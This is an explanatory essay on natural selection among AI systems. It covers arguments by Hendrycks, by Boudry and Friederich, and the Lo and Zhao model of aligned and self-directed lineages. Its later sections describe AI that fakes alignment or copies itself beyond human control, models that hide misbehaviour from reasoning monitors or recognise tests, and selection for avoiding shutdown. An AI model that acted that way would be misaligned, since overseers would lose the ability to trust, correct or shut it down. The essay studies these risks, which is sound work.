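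Of the three traits, kindness depends most on training. An AI has no relatives to help and may one day not need our favours, so the pressures that made people kind won't make it kind. But a developer can reward kindness that would have ruined a forager, such as mercy to an enemy or help that nobody will repay. The drug in Bostrom and colleagues' example faced no obstacle except that selection had never favoured its effect. A developer also has to make sure that the kindness lasts into the tenth hour of a difficult task, when nobody is asking the model what it thinks.

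## Natural selection among AI systems

Training changes the weights of one model at a time, but AI systems also form a population. Companies now run many models, copy the successful ones onto more computers and build new models from old ones, so some kinds spread and others disappear. If natural selection acts on that population, it could favour traits that no developer wanted, including animal drives that a newly built machine might otherwise lack.

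### Whether the conditions for selection hold

Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection are variation, different rates of reproduction, and inheritance. They don't require genes or life, so products can meet them too. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the example of web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users as more websites stopped working with it, and Microsoft replaced it with a browser built on the same technology as its rival, Google's Chrome.

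AI models also seem to meet the conditions for natural selection. They differ in their abilities and habits. New models resemble old ones because developers retrain an existing model, reuse its data and design, or train a new model to imitate its answers (distillation). Models related in these ways form a lineage, and some lineages spread faster than others. Suppose two lineages start with 1,000 chips each, and one earns enough to add 50 per cent more chips every year while the other adds 20 per cent. After ten years, the faster lineage has about 90 per cent of their combined chips, even if neither has any desire to spread.

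### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues roughly as follows:

1. AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions.
2. Competition between companies and between countries will weaken deliberate control over AI, so natural selection may largely determine which systems spread.
3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour.
4. So the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

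Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whatever the system intends. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, because the mother is then ready to mate again sooner. A gene that made lions look after every cub would soon become rare, even though lions know nothing about genes.

Line 1 is hard to dispute. In support of line 2, Hendrycks describes a company whose AI has written good advertisements for a year. The company stops checking them, then lets the AI plan whole campaigns, and later gives it a bank account, because rivals that check everything are slower. He also points out that engineers could read the rules that Deep Blue followed, whereas later systems learned for themselves and became more capable and harder to understand. That history shows developers giving up a useful safety property for better performance. But people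 still chose which systems to build, so it is weaker evidence that deliberate control will give way to natural selection.

For line 3, Hendrycks compares an AI instructed never to break the law with one instructed not to get caught. The second has all the options of the first plus some illegal ones, so it will sometimes earn more and attract more customers. An AI tightly built into a company's work is also harder to switch off, and an AI that only seems useful may sell as well as one that is useful. But these advantages depend on how people respond. If regulators catch most lawbreakers and fine them heavily, the illegal options are worth very little.

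Hendrycks expects that kinship will not protect us, and that reciprocity will protect us only while AI systems need our help. Both might lead AI systems to help one another at our expense. He also doubts that more intelligent systems would reason their way to being good. Such reasoning would protect us only if there are moral truths that reason can discover, those truths are favourable to humans, and the systems act on them. He does not think the outcome is inevitable, and suggests better training objectives, internal constraints similar to a conscience, and regulation.

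### Wolves and dogs

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that we should therefore expect them to be selfish. They rely on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's distinction between paradigmatic and marginal cases of natural selection. In a paradigmatic case, variation comes mostly from small, undirected changes, each individual inherits its traits from one or two parents, and its success depends on those traits more than on luck. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because, although they copy themselves at different rates, nothing produces new variants.

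AI development also differs from the paradigm case of natural selection. Engineers make changes they expect to work, and sometimes redesign a system completely. Companies borrow ideas from one another, so a model can inherit features from many unrelated lineages.

Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that people select AI systems, as they do domestic animals. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. By that standard, cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions just as wolves do, but a dog that bites people may be put down before it has puppies, so selection has favoured gentleness in many breeds. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of defining natural selection broadly enough to include dog breeding, then drawing a conclusion that holds only for blind selection.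 GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 made slightly different copies of itself that competed to survive.

This is a good objection to the step from line 1 to line 4. It doesn't show that AI will be safe, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. Breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for killing efficiently.

Boudry and Friederich answer the concern that market competition might still produce results nobody chose by arguing that competition has made flying safer. Passengers care about crashes, airlines advertise their safety records, and investigators study each accident. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures at the airline and contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI will be harder to regulate because it has so many uses and engineers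 understand neural networks poorly. But they point out that farmers bred crops for thousands of years without knowing about genes, although they sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

The comparison with flying is too favourable to AI in another way, because an airline's customers share the risk of a crash. A company that buys an AI agent may profit when the agent harms somebody else, and its purchases then reward the harm.

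Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection would favour the systems best at avoiding shutdown if AI had "gone feral", that is, if AI systems copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for money and computing time. A reckless person could set this up deliberately, or it could happen by accident.

### Breeders that select for intelligence

The biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels think this danger is closer. In *Evolvable AI*, they argue that current trends may soon produce "evolvable AI", which they define as AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction and define fitness, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control.

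Deliberate selection by breeders is also a concern. Selecting cows for milk doesn't weaken the farmer's control over which cows breed, because a cow that gives more milk is no better at opening gates. But AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might help a system escape their control, according to a diagram by Müller's team in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. This is the best reply to the comparison with dogs, because domestication has worked with animals that could not understand what their breeders were doing.

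In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry replies that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction, and that we are further from dangerous evolution than Müller and his co-authors suggest. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry compares a language model with a moth that has deceptive wing markings. The markings exist because they helped the moth's ancestors leave offspring, whereas a deployed model's future spread does not depend on how well it deceives anybody.

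That last claim is too strong. If customers prefer a model that flatters them, the company has a reason to run more copies of it and base its next model on it. But the company can also notice the flattery and train the next model not to flatter, whereas predators can't choose the traits of the next generation of moths.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appeal to the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The principle supports acting early, but it can't be used to estimate how close the danger is. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) point out that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine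 both a model and the whole system around it.

Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, raise a different possibility, that humans and AI could become a single unit that selection acts on as a whole. Mitochondria descend from free-living bacteria but can now reproduce only inside a cell, and cell and mitochondria evolve largely as one organism. Rainey's earlier *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* separates transitions of this kind from those that only change how information is stored and passed on.

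If an AI could spread only through the children of the person it served, selection would favour AI that kept that person alive and fertile. No AI spreads this way yet. One model serves millions of people, and its successors don't depend on any particular person having children. Merging humans with AI would not remove every conflict either. Mitochondria merged with their host cells long ago, yet in some plants mitochondrial genes still stop the plant from making pollen.

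### How selection could favour helpful AI

The novelist Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat humans kindly because they would depend on us. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when he would be right.

The population consists of AI instances, each with enough computing power to run one copy of a standard model. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. An aligned instance uses part of its resources to provide a service to people, such as public health work, while a self-directed instance uses all of its resources to make more instances. "Aligned" here describes only an instance's behavior, not its goals.

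Helping people therefore slows a lineage down, but selection may not eliminate helpfulness. Instances need someone to restore them after a shared failure, and people may prefer to restore the ones that have been helpful. A single fault, power shortage or shutdown can affect all the instances in a lineage because they share weights and infrastructure. Lo and Zhao mention that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026.

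Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of a shared failure in each generation. The table shows how much two imaginary lineages multiply.

| Lineage | Normal generation | Shared failure | Average growth | Expected log growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | 2 | 0.1 | 1.81 | 0.39 |
| Aligned | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.46 |

The self-directed lineage has the higher average growth factor, 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.81. But growth compounds, so one terrible generation can undo several good ones. In ten generations with one failure, the self-directed lineage grows 51-fold (2⁹ × 0.1) and the aligned one 99-fold (1.8⁹ × 0.5). If they start out equal, the aligned lineage is about 740 times as large after a hundred generations with ten failures.

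Expected log growth predicts which lineage will win in the long run. For the self-directed lineage, it is 0.9 × ln 2 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = 0.39. The simple average is misleading because it depends heavily on rare runs without a failure, in which the self-directed lineage becomes enormous. Brandon's organism with a steady two offspring beats the one that alternates between one and three for the same reason. Luck matters more in the short run. The self-directed lineage has a 35 per cent chance of going ten generations without a failure, which would leave it ahead.

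### Rewards, targeting and autonomy

People can also reward helpful AI in normal times, for example with money, data or hardware. In Lo and Zhao's model, they help an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. The difference between these probabilities is r = 2s − 1, which is 0 if people help at random and 1 if they never make a mistake. Let B be the reward and c the cost of being aligned, both as shares of what an instance normally earns. As long as s is above one half, selection favours full alignment when

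rB ≥ c

An aligned instance then does at least as well as a self-directed one in normal times, and better after a failure. The condition resembles Hamilton's rule, with r measuring how accurately people target rewards instead of relatedness. If alignment reduces earnings by 10 per cent and people choose correctly 80 per cent of the time, r is 0.6 and the reward must be at least 17 per cent of normal earnings.

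If people help AI systems at random, selection favours no alignment at all, however much good the aligned instances do. For example, if one company's AI makes everyone richer and people spend the extra money on AI from every company, the company's rivals gain as much as it does without giving up anything to help people.

Selection may still favour some alignment if people give no rewards in normal times and only restore instances after a failure. The best share of aligned behaviour is then

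p/c − (1 − p) × (1 − s + h_A/h_H) ÷ r

or the nearest possible value if the result falls below 0 or above 1. Here p is the chance of a shared failure, h_A measures how well a lineage can restore itself, and h_H measures how much people's help adds.

The two lineages in the table fit this formula if p and c are both 0.1, people never make mistakes, h_A is 0.1 and h_H is 0.4. The best share is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.25, or 77.5 per cent. A lineage with that mixture would have an expected log growth of 0.462, slightly higher than the fully aligned lineage's 0.460.

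With the other numbers unchanged, selection favours no alignment if people choose correctly 73 per cent of the time or less. Even if they always choose correctly, it favours none once the lineage can restore itself about 1.1 times as well as people can. The limits are stricter when failures are rarer. With a 2 per cent chance of failure and a penalty of 10 per cent, restoration can sustain at most 20 per cent alignment, and none once the lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can.

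Lo and Zhao expect selection to push lineages towards these limits. If investing in its own backups protects a lineage more than spending the same resources on helping people, selection abruptly starts to favour backups. A growing AI population can also spread a fixed amount of human help too thinly. People also have a reason to stop choosing carefully, because checking which AI is helpful takes effort, while everybody may share the benefits. Each person would therefore rather leave the checking to someone else.

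Partial alignment may also be too little for humans to survive if self-directed AI does enough harm. Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 random combinations of parameters for AI that cannot restore itself. Selection favoured enough alignment in 2.4 per cent of them without rewards in normal times, and in 36 per cent with a reward of 20 per cent. The parameter ranges were only illustrative, so these figures don't estimate our chances. In the model, AI that depends entirely on people for restoration cannot wipe us out, because its own numbers collapse as ours fall.

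### What the model leaves out

Lo and Zhao did not test their model on real AI systems. They have no record of shared failures from which to estimate p, and they assume that each instance inherits a tendency to help and acts on it at random. If all the instances in a lineage act together instead, the lineage cannot mix behaviours, and selection favours either full alignment or none.

The model also lets people restore one instance and abandon another from the same lineage. In practice, a repair to shared weights would usually fix every copy, as Lo and Zhao recognise elsewhere in the paper. People might still choose between lineages, by paying to repair the helpful company's AI and dropping its rival's, but the model assumes they can choose between individual instances.

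Even so, the model shows that line 3 of Hendrycks's argument does not hold in general, because selection can favour making sacrifices to help others. It also supports his warning that reciprocity protects us only while AI systems need something from us.

An AI capable enough to design its own successors might not need selection to improve them. Harris (2026), whom Lo and Zhao cite, has modelled how such systems evolve. Boudry and Friederich expect them to plan their own development, which would make that development even less blind than dog breeding. But selection would still operate despite this foresight, because if several AI systems design successors and one system's successors spread faster, its lineage will become more common whatever the others had planned.

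### A dispute about incentives

The journal *Philosophy of AI* has published a dispute over a related argument. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss several ways humanity might survive AI. One is that powerful AI systems might not want to destroy us, perhaps because they are indifferent to human affairs. Cappelen et al. object that there would be strong selection pressure to design systems that are not indifferent. This seems right, since nobody would pay for a system with no interest in the work they wanted it to do.

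In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) replies that an AI that cares about human affairs need not want to destroy humanity. If economic incentives work against indifferent AI, they should work even more strongly against AI that wants to kill its customers. Cappelen and colleagues respond by defending three of their other arguments, but not this one. They add, however, that AI systems may face hostile conditions, constantly destroyed and replaced by better models, and that a desire for self-preservation would then be more likely to lead to catastrophe.

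Svarc's reply is convincing for dangers that buyers can see. No company would knowingly choose a model that planned to destroy it. Incentives work less well against dangers that appear only later or fall on someone other than the buyer.

### What today's breeders select for

By Boudry and Friederich's definition, AI is still mostly domesticated, since people decide which models to train, release and retire, but that control is weakening in places. A company that publishes a model's weights can't stop others from copying and modifying them. Models also produce much of the training data for later models, as with the 10 trillion generated tokens used for K2, so behaviors that nobody chose can pass from one model to another.

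Developers, users and regulators all help select AI systems, but they look for different things. Users mostly choose a model for its price and how well it seems to do their work, and they can rarely find out how it treats strangers. Developers can test for that, and regulators can require them to, but all three groups have to judge by what they can observe. Darwin noticed the same limitation in animal breeders: "Man can act only on external and visible characters".

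Lo and Zhao work out what happens when evaluators who sometimes make mistakes penalise AI that looks self-directed. They add two other types of AI. A "display" type is self-directed but gives up some growth to look aligned, and an "escape" type gives up some growth to copy itself where humans have no control. In their example, real alignment reduces growth by 10 per cent, display by 15 per cent and escape by 20 per cent, and evaluators misjudge one instance in ten. The table gives each type's growth as a share of what an unpenalised self-directed instance would achieve.

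| Growth lost by an instance judged self-directed | Self-directed | Aligned | Display | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

In this example, selection favours real alignment only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. A weaker penalty favours instances that stay self-directed. A harsher one favours instances that only display alignment, because evaluators sometimes punish honest instances by mistake, while the pretenders give something up to avoid punishment altogether. Better evaluation would help more than harsher punishment. If evaluators misjudged only one instance in a hundred, even a penalty of 100 per cent would favour real alignment.

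A similar problem can arise within one training run, as with models that learn to seek reward. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which models were penalised when their written reasoning showed misbehaviour. The models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping. In the tests that followed the UK AISI incident, the newer Claude models that behaved better were also more likely to suspect a test, which leaves some doubt about the results. A developer that releases whichever model behaves best in testing may be selecting for good behaviour, skill at recognising tests, or both.

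In Lo and Zhao's model, alignment established through penalties fades once evaluators stop applying them, unless people continue to favour helpful AI in other ways. If failures are rare, people help all AI equally, and alignment reduces an instance's reproductive success by 5 per cent, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed instances falls to about 8 per cent of its earlier value after 50 AI generations. At three months per generation, that would take twelve and a half years.
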